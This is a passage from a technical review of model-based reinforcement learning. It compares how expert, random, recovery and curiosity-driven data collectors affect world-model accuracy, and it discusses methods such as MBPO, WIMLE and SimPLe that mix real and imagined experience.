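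Bateman and colleagues turn this into a measure of action sensitivity. They compare the model's prediction when it knows the action, p̂(s′|s, a), with its average prediction over the actions the policy might have taken, p̂(s′|s). The score is the average advantage of knowing the action, and their theorem caps it:

average of [log p̂(s′|s, a) − log p̂(s′|s)] ≤ I(A; S′ | S).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between action and next state, which is how much the action actually reveals about the next state once the current state is known. In the corridor, ignoring the end cells, it is 0.08 bits for the expert and 1 bit for the coin flipper. The proof uses the probability that each action was taken, given the states before and after a step. This gives two distributions over actions, one computed from the environment's real probabilities and the other from the model's.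 The difference between the two sides of the inequality equals the average divergence between these distributions, which is never negative.

The cap holds strictly only when the model is tested on the same mix of states and actions it was trained on. A weak policy's actions vary more than an expert's, so the cap is higher on its rollouts. A model trained on expert data can approach that higher cap if the expert's rare deviations give it enough to learn from. Bateman and colleagues found an example in Four Rooms, a small grid world of four connected rooms. With 150 expert trajectories, their model predicted that the agent would move as the expert would have, whatever action the model was given. With 300,000 trajectories from the same expert, it responded correctly to almost every action.

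The delay is probably worst in tasks that need precision. If small changes in an action ruin the result, successful demonstrations have to be nearly identical, so they contain little evidence about what other actions do.

### Random, recovery and expert data on the same task

Bateman and colleagues also compared collectors in Four Rooms by training identical models at nine data sizes on data from random actions and from three trained policies. They checked the models' predictions for every action in every state of five room layouts, so the test did not favour any collector's data. Random data gave the best results. Across the models, the action-sensitivity score and the accuracy of the predicted states had a correlation of 0.979.

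One of the trained policies observed only its surroundings and trained for 300 million steps. Another was the same policy stopped at 50 million steps. The policy stopped early had a return about 11% lower (0.587 against 0.657), but its action entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choice of action is, was nearly five times as high (0.252 against 0.054). In a deterministic environment, action entropy is also the most that an action can reveal about the next state, so by this measure the unfinished policy is a far more informative data collector than the finished one.

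In Four Rooms, each random rollout started from a randomly chosen state, an advantage that a real robot would lack. When Bateman and colleagues started every random rollout from the same place, the resulting models were much worse, because the random agent seldom left its first room and recorded little about the others. Most of the advantage of random data had come from the varied starting points, which give the access to arbitrary states that the strongest guarantees in the previous section assume.

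Push-T is a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm has to push a T-shaped block onto a target and the model has to predict the camera's view. One collector of training data was an expert. Another alternated between the expert and a random walk, so its data contained many recoveries from bad positions. Bateman and colleagues tested the models on rollouts from policies that had not supplied the training data: a weak policy that imitates the demonstrations, a policy that pushes the block away from the target, and a mixture of the two that represents a learner making mistakes. The scores below give the share of relevant pixels that the model predicted correctly over 33 steps. At each step, the score uses either the arm or the block, whichever the model predicted worse.

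| Training data | Weak imitator | Imitator with mistakes | Pushing away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.203 | 0.378 | 0.147 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.224 | 0.432 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 recovery episodes | 0.266 | 0.466 | 0.226 |

On all three tests, 3,000 episodes from the clumsier collector gave better results than 300,000 from the expert. A hundred times more expert data only raised the score for the arm alone from 0.267 to 0.275 on the weak imitator's rollouts.

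Random actions did less well in Push-T than in Four Rooms. Push-T has more dimensions of movement and a narrower range of starting positions, so random actions reach a smaller share of the states that matter. Bateman and colleagues also found that the best data source depended on which policy's rollouts they tested on. They trained only one model per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance, and the recovery data still required an expert. The comparison supports varied data over expert data, but the variety came from mixing skilled actions with mistakes.

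### Planning with data that never solve the task

Better predictions matter only if an agent can use them. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could do so, using 23 fixed datasets from simple navigation tasks, none of which contained rewards. Its world model compresses each image and predicts how the compressed version changes with the action. To reach a goal, the agent searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted states come close to the compressed image of the goal. The paper compared this agent with five methods that learn to act without a world model.

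In one environment, a point moves between two rooms joined by a door on a 64-by-64-pixel map. A good dataset contained 3 million transitions from rollouts that mostly kept to one direction. In a poor dataset, the point moved in a new random direction at every step, so it jittered around its starting position. The greatest distance between any two positions in a rollout averaged about 28 pixels in the good data and 10 in the poor data.

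With the good data, the world-model planner did worst of the six methods, reaching the goal in 79.6% of trials while the others reached it in 86% to 100%. As Sobal and colleagues replaced good rollouts with random ones, however, the planner held up much better than four of the other five. They attribute this to what each method learns from. A method that learns to reach goals from the order of states in a rollout gets no examples of distant goals from jittery random rollouts, but the planner needs only single steps, which those rollouts still provide.

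Short rollouts produced the same pattern. Crossing the map from corner to corner takes about 90 steps, so a dataset of 16-step rollouts contains no full crossing. The planner could still combine these rollouts into a full route, but most of the other methods failed.

The planner's success rate fell to 34.4% when Sobal and colleagues removed every rollout that passed through the door, leaving data that covered both rooms but not the connection between them. Four of the other methods fell further, to between 8.4% and 26.3%. The fifth, HILP, learns a map of distances between states and still succeeded every time, so a world model isn't the only way to reuse poor data.

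The random rollouts also started from random places. With around 30,000 of them, even an agent that moves erratically covers a small map completely. In a second environment, a set of mazes, Sobal and colleagues again used random starts and random actions. The planner was the only method that reliably solved mazes with new layouts, even after training on as few as five layouts. Collecting the data didn't require solving the mazes, because the starting positions were spread throughout them.

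### Where random play does not get far

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models for Atari* (Kim, 2026) assumes that good players must supply much of the data. Many games don't let an agent start halfway through, and a random player never reaches the later stages of games such as Hero, Frostbite and Qbert, so a model trained on random play would have no information about those stages. Kim also rejects using only data from a deterministic expert, because the model then typically fails as soon as the new policy strays from the expert's path.

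As a compromise, Kim trained an expert for each of 26 games and recorded 100,000 transitions from each, mixing in random actions. At step i, the expert acted randomly with probability 1 − log₁₀(1 + i)/5, which starts at 100%, falls to 60% after about 100 steps and to 20% after about 10,000, and ends near zero. Overall, about 9% of the actions were random.

Kim then trained new policies inside models fitted to these data. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the median result across the games was 0.770. In Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest the new policy beat the expert that had supplied the data.

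This is strong evidence that mixed data from a good player can train a good policy, but it is little evidence about weak collectors. Kim's experiments varied the size of the model but not the collector, so the failure of random data is a plausible assumption that they did not test. The method also depends on more data than it appears to, because each expert had already practised for hundreds of millions of steps in the real game. An agent starting from nothing would have to learn to reach the game's later stages itself.

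Random collection has caused similar problems for language models. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) compares training on optimal plans with training on random walks through planning puzzles. It included random walks because earlier work on board games found that models trained only on optimal moves formed poor representations of the board. But the walks kept returning to visited states and left regions far from the start unexplored, so the study added a modified version of them.

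*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A small language model first learned to predict the results of moves and then learned to play by reinforcement learning. When random moves replaced its own moves in the prediction data, the model later played substantially worse. The random data also replaced the model's own reasoning with one fixed sentence, repeated at every step, and this may account for part of the drop in performance.

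### Earlier and later checkpoints of one policy

Engineers save copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints. Collecting data with different checkpoints varies how much training the collector has had without changing anything else about it. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) followed robot policies as they learned from demonstrations, and measured how often a policy succeeds in a single attempt and how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts from the same starting position.

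Two policies can have the same success rate on single attempts but differ in how often they succeed at least once in several attempts. Suppose a task has two starting positions. One policy succeeds half the time from each, while another always succeeds from the first and never from the second. Both succeed in 50% of single attempts. Given ten attempts per position, the first policy succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time, but the second does so only 50% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that long training moves policies from the first pattern towards the second, so they become more reliable where they already succeed but lose their occasional successes from harder positions.

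One experiment, run on two tasks, trained world models on 200 demonstrations of a task plus 1,000 rollouts, failures included, from either an earlier policy checkpoint or the final one. The two checkpoints had similar success rates in single attempts, but the earlier one had broader coverage. The models were then tested on new rollouts from checkpoints across the whole training run. The model trained on the earlier checkpoint's rollouts made smaller errors on both tasks when predicting one, two and three steps ahead, but the gains were small. Two steps ahead, its error was 0.1033 against 0.1059 on a threading task (2.5% lower) and 0.1275 against 0.1291 on a mug-clearing task (1.2% lower).

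The gain was larger on a real robot performing a version of Push-T. Sun and colleagues added 200 rollouts from one checkpoint or the other to the human demonstrations, and the earlier checkpoint's rollouts improved the predicted video by 1.1 decibels, which is roughly a fifth less squared error. The earlier checkpoint also performed the task better on this robot, so its data may have been better only because it was more skilled.

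In a related test, a critic ranked possible actions by how likely each was to lead to success. A critic trained on the earlier checkpoint's rollouts ordered pairs of actions correctly 53.4% of the time on threading and 58.9% on the mug task, compared with 52.1% and 54.7% for one trained on the final checkpoint's rollouts. Guessing would give 50%.

These results favour the broader of two policies with similar success rates. They don't show that a much weaker policy would have collected better data, and even an early checkpoint had already learned from 200 demonstrations.

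### Learning from another agent's mistakes

In the studies so far, the collector's data were either rich or poor in themselves. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, asked whether the same data are equally useful to an agent that did not collect them. They used DreamerV3, a widely used system that trains its policy entirely on imagined rollouts, on 31 simulated tasks with three kinds of agent:

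- An "active" agent learned in the normal way, by acting and adding its transitions to the data.
- A "passive" agent never acted during training. It learned from everything that the active agent had recorded, from its first clumsy steps to its best performance.
- A "tandem" agent never acted either. It saw exactly the same batches of data as the active agent in exactly the same order, and differed only in the random numbers that set its network's starting weights.

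The passive and tandem agents generally did worse than the active agent, especially the tandem agents. In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Chen and colleagues counted how often the places each trained agent visited appeared in the training data. The median count was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The passive and tandem agents had visited places where their models had little data.

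Only the active agent can try the actions its model overrates and so correct those overestimates. A passive agent's model is initialised differently and makes different mistakes, which the active agent's data don't correct. Chen and colleagues also gave the offline agents a world model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training. Performance still dropped, by varying amounts, so the policy network also contributes errors.

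A fixed dataset can therefore include play at every skill level and still be inadequate, because it lacks the particular mistakes that the new policy will make. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm fills this gap by drawing half of each batch from the current policy.

Adding exploration data to the offline dataset also reduced the losses, while expert demonstrations alone were not enough for high performance. An agent that returned to the environment on an adaptive schedule recovered the active agent's performance with new interactions equal to 6% of its offline dataset. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone recording expert demonstrations also record exploration.

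### Sending a separate policy to find the gaps

If a model's errors are concentrated where data are thin, an agent could look for those places deliberately. To study where errors occur, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on 427 hours of video from 200 simulated control tasks. They looked for hallucinations, meaning predicted video that looks smooth and plausible but departs from what the environment would do. Some hallucinations began with the image itself, as when the model replaced an unfamiliar maze with one from its training data. In others the model ignored the action, the failure that Bateman and colleagues trace to expert data. Others built up over a long rollout, as when a ball jumped back into play after a point in Pong.

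Errors were concentrated in the regions with the least data, especially at the edges of the area the data covered. Hansen and Wang could predict these errors without knowing the right answer, using two signals. The first is how much the model's prediction changes when it is turned into an image and compressed again. A large change suggests that the image contains something the model can't represent properly. The second is how much the predictions vary when the model repeats them with different random numbers. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with the quality of the predicted rollouts. Training equally on every task, so that tasks with long recordings no longer dominated, fixed part of the problem without new data. The model then predicted better and responded more to actions.

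Signals of this kind can serve as a reward for collecting data. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, review such methods, which researchers often describe as curiosity. In one family of them, the agent has an exploration policy separate from the policy that performs the task. Systems such as Plan2Explore and MAX work roughly as follows:

1. Train several world models on the same real data, each from different starting weights.
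2. For an imagined state and action, compare the models' predictions. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are thin, so use the disagreement as a reward.
3. Train the exploration policy to collect this reward.
4. Run the exploration policy in the real environment, add the transitions to the data and refit the models.

The task policy learns from the same models but uses the task's own reward. Keeping curiosity separate matters because adding it to the task reward changes which behaviour is best, as Sutton's bonus for long-untried actions did.

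Latyshev and Panov also describe methods that reward the model's actual prediction error. An agent can compute that error only after seeing the real next state, whereas it can compute disagreement for imagined states and so plan its exploration in advance. Prediction error also keeps rewarding an agent for watching something random, such as television static, because the agent never learns to predict it. Models that have seen enough static should make similar predictions about it, so their disagreement should fade.

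Bateman and colleagues chose a different reward, aimed at action sensitivity. The reward is large when a step's result makes it easy to tell which action was taken and that action is rare in the existing data. If the corridor's expert steps left 1% of the time, a step left earns log 100, or about 4.6, and a step right earns about 0.01. Static on a television earns nothing because it gives no clue about the action. A further term rewards states that are rare in the data. Their method, Action Influence Maximization (AIM), fits this reward to the existing data and trains a policy to earn it while staying fairly close to recorded behaviour. The policy then gathers 100 episodes, and the cycle repeats.

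One experiment on Push-T started from about 3,000 expert demonstrations and collected 500 more episodes over five rounds. The resulting model predicted the arm's position on the weak imitator's rollouts as well as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes, about 85 times as much data. In the longer 33-step test, which scores the arm and the block together, it scored 0.344 on those rollouts, against 0.224 for the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. It did slightly worse than that model on the other two policies, scoring 0.411 against 0.432 for the imitator with mistakes and 0.165 against 0.198 for the policy that pushes the block away.

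A curiosity method based on prediction error did not help in the same way. Adding 500 of its episodes to the demonstrations raised the score for the block but lowered it for the arm. Bateman and colleagues suggest that its data formed "islands", regions so far from the demonstrations that the model could not connect them to anything it already predicted well. AIM seems to have succeeded in large part because it stayed close to the demonstrations and worked outwards. Keeping the reward from the first round for all 500 episodes gave a 10% higher score on the weak imitator's rollouts than refitting it after each round.

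AIM therefore depends on starting from demonstrations. An agent that starts with random play has no expert behaviour to explore around and, like Dann and colleagues' error-seeking policy, can't look for errors in places it can't yet reach.

### Better predictions and better policies

Bateman and colleagues judged their models by the accuracy of the predicted video and did not train policies on them. Sun and colleagues also measured only prediction error in their world-model tests. Hansen and Wang measured both prediction and reward, so their comparison of collectors is the most informative about whether better prediction leads to higher reward.

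They took ten tasks that their model had not seen and collected 50 trajectories per task with each kind of collector. They then trained the model further on those data, and the agent used it to plan its actions. In the table, rollout quality is the improvement, in decibels, over repeating the last real image. Action sensitivity is the model's error when given the wrong actions divided by its error when given the right ones, so a value near 1 means that the actions make little difference. The task score runs from 0 to 1, and an agent that acts at random scores 0.118.

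| Collector | Rollout quality | Action sensitivity | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.52 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| An agent that does nothing | +0.66 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +4.02 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

After its model was trained on random data, the planner scored nearly twice as much as random play. But it had scored higher, at 0.276, using the same pretrained model with no new data. Training on random trajectories apparently made the planner worse, even though the predicted video improved greatly. Much of the original model's error was in drawing unfamiliar scenes, which a planner may not need to get right.

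Random and expert data led to almost the same prediction quality and action sensitivity, but expert data led to a much higher task score. Human play led to better predictions than expert data but the same task score. Hansen and Wang offer two reasons why random data lead to lower scores. A random policy doesn't guarantee broad coverage of the state space, and a planner pursuing a goal visits only a narrow part of it, so accuracy elsewhere adds little to its score. Random data probably also contain few rewards, so the model would predict poorly which imagined futures are worth pursuing.

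Curiosity-driven exploration came closest to replacing skilled collectors. For each decision, the agent imagined several possible trajectories and carried out the one with the strongest sign of hallucination. With this data, collected without any expert or human, the planner reached about 90% of its score with expert data. The averages use only three test episodes per task, so the smaller gaps in the table may not be reliable. The agent also started from a model already trained on 200 related tasks, which a learner starting from nothing would not have.

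Prediction error can still be a good guide to policy quality when the data stay the same. Kim compared models of different sizes on identical Atari datasets and found that the one with lower error on held-out data usually produced the better policy. This was the smaller model in Amidar and Qbert and the larger one in Demon Attack. When the collector changes, however, the test data may resemble one collector's behaviour more than another's, so a model can score well on them and still be wrong in the states its own policy will visit. Kim also found that policies tended to be better in games where a separate network predicted rewards more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.414.

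## Online experiments that mix real and imagined experience

An agent that learns online keeps acting in the environment while it trains, so its designer has to decide how much of the policy's training comes from real transitions and how much from the world model. Model-free methods train the policy on real transitions alone. At the other extreme, agents use real transitions only to fit the model and train the policy entirely on imagined rollouts. The choice is hard when the policy starts out weak, because early in training the agent has too few real transitions to learn much from and its model is at its least accurate.

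### Short rollouts that branch from real states

The best-known scheme between the two ends is Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that trains a critic and a policy on stored real transitions. MBPO keeps SAC's update rule and adds imagined transitions to the data. It repeats four steps:

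1. Fit seven models to all the real transitions so far. Each model is a neural network that predicts a mean and a spread for the next state and reward, and each learns from its own random resample of the data.
2. Take one real step with the current policy and store it.
3. Pick 400 stored states at random and start an imagined rollout of k steps from each. At every step the current policy chooses the action, and one of the seven models, picked at random, supplies the result.
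4. Update the critic and the policy 20 to 40 times, each time on a batch that mixes real and imagined transitions.

By default, MBPO refits its models only every 250 real steps, according to *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023). *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the real share of each batch as 5%, or about 13 transitions in a batch of 256. But SAC normally makes one update per real step and MBPO makes at least 20, so MBPO samples about as many real transitions per real step as SAC does, in addition to the imagined ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 5 to 20 imagined transitions per real one as typical once the model is good enough to trust.

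Several earlier methods started every imagined rollout at the beginning of the task, so practising step 900 of a 1,000-step task required a 900-step rollout. MBPO can start from a recorded state at step 900, imagine a few steps and use the critic to estimate the reward after that. The short rollouts limit compounding error. If each prediction had a 2% chance of going badly wrong, 26% of 15-step rollouts would fail, compared with 98% of 200-step rollouts.

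The imagined steps also make the policy less dependent on old data. The stored transitions contain the actions of earlier, usually worse policies, while the current policy chooses the actions in the rollouts. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes this as moving the training data towards what the current policy would do. But the rollouts still start from states that earlier policies reached. A region that no policy has reached enters the training data only when a short rollout happens to lead there.

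### How long the rollouts should be

Janner and colleagues derive a bound in which compounding error and dependence on the old policy pull the horizon in opposite directions. Let V(π) be the current policy's real reward and Vₖ(π) the reward it earns in rollouts that follow the old policy in the real environment and then branch into the model for k steps. Their bound simplifies to

V(π) ≥ Vₖ(π) − 2r/(1 − γ) × [γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m].

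Here r is the largest reward on a single step, ε_π measures how far the current policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's one-step error on the states the current policy visits. Both ε_π and ε_m range from 0 to 1. The ε_π part shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts follow the current policy for longer, while the ε_m part grows by the same amount with each imagined step.

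Lengthening the rollouts from k to k + 1 steps reduces the bracket by γᵏ ε_π and adds ε_m, so an extra step tightens the bound as long as γᵏ ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best horizon is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more. The bound guarantees nothing at these values, because it allows a loss of almost 2,000r at the 11-step horizon and no policy can earn more than 100r in total. It is still useful for showing that the horizon should lengthen as the model improves.

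An agent can't easily measure ε_m, the model's error under the new policy, because its data come from the old one. The first version of the bound used a worst-case estimate, the model's error on the old data plus 2ε_π, where ε_π is the size of the policy change. Each imagined step added this amount to the bound and removed only γᵏ ε_π, which is always smaller, so the best horizon was zero and the agent was better off without a model. Janner and colleagues then measured how the error grows. They fitted models to one policy's data, kept improving the policy without refitting, and tested the models on each new policy. The error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly for models with more training data. If the error grows by 0.3 for each unit of ε_π, a policy change of 0.1 adds 0.03, and imagined steps help as long as the error on the old data is below 0.07.

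This reasoning favours short rollouts at the start, when data are few, and longer ones later. MBPO follows it with a hand-set schedule for each task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the rollout length k stays at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps, then rises linearly to 15 at 100,000 steps. For the four-legged Ant it reaches 25 over the same period, and for the Humanoid it reaches 25 only at 300,000 steps. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, keeps one-step rollouts throughout.

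### MBPO's results and ablations

Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with SAC and other methods on simulated robots, averaging five runs per method. MBPO learned about ten times faster than the model-free methods on some tasks and reached similar final performance. On Ant, it earned as much reward after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. These results compare whole agents on one family of tasks. MBPO learns very little on some other tasks, such as hopper-stand in *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024).

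MBPO makes many more updates per real step than SAC normally does, but ablations on Hopper suggest that the extra updates alone explain little of its speed. When Janner and colleagues ran SAC with the same number of updates and no imagined data, it learned only slightly faster than ordinary SAC and far more slowly than MBPO. Lai and colleagues ran a similar control and found that SAC with 20 updates per step did worse than ordinary SAC on some complex tasks, including Ant, probably because it overfitted to its few real transitions.

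Fixing the horizon at one step throughout training, instead of following the schedule, kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the policy learned less from them than from shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. Taking one imagined step from a real state is close to Sutton's original Dyna, and it already yields 400 imagined transitions per real step. Using the model to improve the critic's targets instead, a technique related to the mixing of value estimates in the next section, also worked well with a single imagined step.

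Janner and colleagues looked for model exploitation on Hopper and found little. The policy's reward in the model closely followed its real reward, and across the tasks the models tended to underestimate real reward. Such pessimistic errors can persist, as the corridor example showed.

The starting policy in these experiments was as weak as in the corridor. MBPO trained its first models on a few thousand steps of poor hopping or walking, with no demonstrations, and the policy improved anyway. The tasks help because they reward every bit of forward movement, so even an untrained robot that stumbles forward a few centimetres records useful differences in reward.

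### How much of the data should be real

Lai and colleagues argue that training should rely more on imagined data early on, even though the model is poorer then, and shift towards real data later. They analysed a simplified method that fits a critic to sampled transitions, taking a share β of them from the real environment and the rest from the model. With 10,000 real transitions, a share of 50% gives the critic 20,000 transitions in total, and a share of 5% gives it 200,000. The smaller share reduces the error from having too few examples but exposes the critic to more of the model's mistakes. As real data accumulate, the shortage of examples matters less, so the best β rises.

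The analysis treats the model's accuracy as fixed. In practice a model also improves with more data, which is a reason to use it more, and the theorem doesn't establish which effect is stronger. Lai and colleagues tested this by training a second learner to tune MBPO. At regular intervals during a run, it could raise or lower the real share, the horizon and the number of policy updates, and decide whether to refit the models. Its reward was the agent's average score. On all six tasks, the learned schedule raised the real share as training went on and beat MBPO's original settings, with ten runs per method. When the second learner controlled only the real share, with everything else at MBPO's settings, it kept much of the gain on almost every task.

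The ratio-only test is good evidence that the mix itself matters. But the tuned agents look more data-efficient than they are, because the learning curves leave out the experience used to train the tuner. Lai and colleagues trained it in advance on repeated runs of MBPO, usually a third to a half as long as the final ones. The best rollout length also depended on the simulator. On three tasks in the PyBullet physics simulator, even two-step rollouts performed worse than one-step rollouts.

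In *Learning to Reweight Imaginary Transitions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2021) suggest that a poor model can be worth using early because even imagined transitions with fairly large errors can improve a very inaccurate critic. The same errors become harmful once the critic is better than the model.

A small experiment in *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (2025) added 0, 400 or 800 imagined rollouts to the training data and changed nothing else. More rollouts made early learning faster and steadier, which saved real trials, but all three agents ended with nearly the same reward.

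### Weighting each imagined transition

Mixing real and imagined data in fixed shares treats all imagined transitions alike, although the model may be accurate about some and very wrong about others. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each imagined transition according to how uncertain the models are about it. It otherwise resembles MBPO, using seven models and starting rollouts from real states.

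For each imagined state and action, every model makes four predictions using different random numbers, which gives 28 in all. The uncertainty σ is their standard deviation, averaged over the reward and all the state variables. It is high if the models disagree, which usually means that data are thin, and also if each model predicts a wide range of outcomes because the environment itself is unpredictable. The weight is

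w = 1/(σ + 1).

An imagined transition with an uncertainty of 0 gets a weight of 1, an uncertainty of 1 gives 0.5 and an uncertainty of 3 gives 0.25. Real transitions always have a weight of 1. The agent multiplies each transition's loss by its weight when it updates the critic and policy. Suppose the critic has two estimates of an action's value, 2 from a real transition and 10 from an imagined one with an uncertainty of 3. The critic settles on (2 + 0.25 × 10)/1.25 = 3.6, instead of the unweighted average of 6.

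The theoretical argument for the weights comes from statistics, where the best average of noisy measurements of one quantity weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. WIMLE's rule preserves that order but is much gentler. Inverse variance would count a transition with σ = 1 nine times as much as one with σ = 3, while WIMLE counts it twice as much. Aghabozorgi and colleagues also prove that positive weights don't change the critic's target for any state and action. This is reassuring if the predictions are noisy but right on average. But if an action has only imagined transitions, all with the same error, the weights only change how fast the critic learns that error. The weights also don't protect against an error that all seven models share. If every model predicted that the untried jump in the corridor reaches the goal, the imagined jump would keep its full weight.

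WIMLE's models take random numbers as an extra input. During training, a model generates several candidate outcomes for each recorded transition and is adjusted to bring only the closest one nearer to what happened, so different random numbers come to produce different outcomes. If a robot's foot either grips or slips, the model can predict each outcome separately. A standard model predicts a single average outcome with some spread around it, so it would predict something in between that never happens.

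Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested WIMLE on 40 simulated tasks, with ten runs each. The table compares it with SimbaV2 and BRO, two strong model-free agents. Each score averages the middle half of the runs, and a score of 1 is roughly the maximum or the standard for solving the task.

| Tasks | Real steps | WIMLE | SimbaV2 | BRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and humanoid movement | 100,000 | 0.140 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
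| Dog and humanoid movement | 1 million | 0.897 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid robot) | 100,000 | 0.169 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid robot) | 1 million | 0.898 | 0.799 | 0.530 |
| MyoSuite (hand with muscles) | 100,000 | 0.460 | 0.724 | 0.440 |
| MyoSuite (hand with muscles) | 1 million | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

WIMLE had its largest lead on the bodies that are harder to control, and it solved 8 of the 14 HumanoidBench tasks, compared with 5 for SimbaV2 and 4 for BRO. On MyoSuite, WIMLE was well behind SimbaV2 early on and caught up only as both neared the maximum. The agents differ in their networks and training as well as in whether they use a model, so we can't tell from the table how much of the lead comes from imagined data. Aghabozorgi and colleagues also chose the horizon separately for each task, from 1 to 10 steps.

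The WIMLE ablations on one task, teaching a humanoid to run, are more informative. They compared WIMLE with a version that gave every transition a weight of 1 and a version that used no imagined data, with everything else unchanged. The unweighted version learned more slowly than WIMLE, and early in training it was sometimes worse than the version without imagined data. Unweighted data from an early model can therefore set back a weak policy. With weights, performance improved as the horizon grew from one step to four and then six, and it held up at eight. Replacing WIMLE's model with a standard one made the results much worse, even with the same weighting.

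The uncertainty-based weights could be high at the start of training, because models with hardly any data did not yet estimate their own uncertainty reliably. The weights then fell, and rose again as data accumulated. Uncertainty weighting is thus least dependable for an agent that has only just started, although it still helped early on in the humanoid experiments.

Huang and colleagues had used a different weight five years earlier. They trained a small network to weight imagined transitions so that updates on them would reduce the critic's and policy's losses on real ones. The table gives the same agent's average reward after 200,000 real steps with and without the weights.

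| Task | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,034 | 4,614 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,854 | 9,780 |
| Hopper | 2,203 | 2,824 |
| Slim Humanoid | 1,437 | 11,756 |
| Swimmer | 27 | 82 |
| Walker2d | 2,674 | 4,962 |

Weighting the imagined data improved results on five tasks but worsened them on HalfCheetah, where giving that data less weight may have removed useful training experience. The gain on Slim Humanoid is less certain than it looks because the standard deviation was about 11,000.

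### Training the policy only on imagined data

Aghabozorgi and colleagues also removed all real transitions from WIMLE's critic and policy updates, which lowered performance only slightly. The agent still needed real transitions to fit its models and real states to start its rollouts.

Other systems take this approach from the outset. PlaNet (2019), which learns from images, begins with a handful of episodes of random actions, fits a model and then plans inside it before each move. It has no separate policy, but its successors in the Dreamer series train one. DreamerV3, the version Chen and colleagues studied, first learns from data collected by its own untrained policy. It scored only 0.010 on the dog and humanoid tasks above after a million steps, so training in imagination doesn't by itself overcome a weak start.

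Much of the evidence for this approach comes from a test called Atari 100k, in which an agent gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 video games. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) set this budget for a system called SimPLe. In the first of its 15 rounds, a random policy plays 6,400 steps, or roughly eight minutes, and SimPLe fits a video model to them. It then trains the policy inside the model and uses the improved policy to collect another 6,400 steps for the next round. Ha and Schmidhuber could stop after one round of random play, but Kaiser and colleagues judged that random play was unlikely to show everything about these games.

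SimPLe's policy trained on 15.2 million imagined steps, about 150 for each real one. The rollout restarted from a recorded real state every 50 steps, and the critic's estimate stood in for the rewards after the cutoff. Kaiser and colleagues also fed the model some of its predictions during training so that it would learn to cope with its errors. They changed the training loss so that it no longer rewarded further accuracy on pixels the model already predicted with more than 97% confidence, so that training would focus on small but important objects, such as the ball in Pong.

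SimPLe did poorly with 20,000 real steps, did almost as well with 50,000 as with 100,000, and kept improving up to about 500,000. Much of its performance therefore came from the rounds after the random first batch. At 100,000 steps it beat Rainbow, a leading model-free agent, in most games, but Rainbow's settings were suited to longer training. After other researchers retuned Rainbow for short training, each agent won 13 of the 26 games. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) attributes SimPLe's apparent advantage to its larger number of network updates, and notes that its full training took more than three weeks per run. Unlike the Hopper ablations, the original comparison had no model-free control with the same number of updates, so it shows that SimPLe as a whole could learn from little data, but shows little about what its imagined data contributed.

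The later agent JEDI (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) predicts a compressed version of each image instead of the image itself. It matches or exceeds strong earlier agents on several summary scores across the 26 games, though Lim and colleagues reported the better of two settings for each game, which favours JEDI somewhat. A run takes 38 hours on one graphics processor, against 98 for DIAMOND, an agent of similar strength that predicts whole images.

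Model-free agents remain competitive, however. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 scored 20,300 in Battle Zone against 12,422 for an improved Rainbow, but 10 against 14 in Breakout. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken through traffic and earns nothing until it has crossed the road. DreamerV3 scored 0, while SPR, a model-free agent that learns to predict its own future representations, scored 21. An agent that has never completed a crossing has no reward to plan with, like Dyna on its first trip through the maze.

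### Strong agents with weak world models

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested whether a high Atari score shows that the agent has learned a good model of the game. They trained five agents on Pong, froze each agent's finished world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own training method. They then ran each new policy in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

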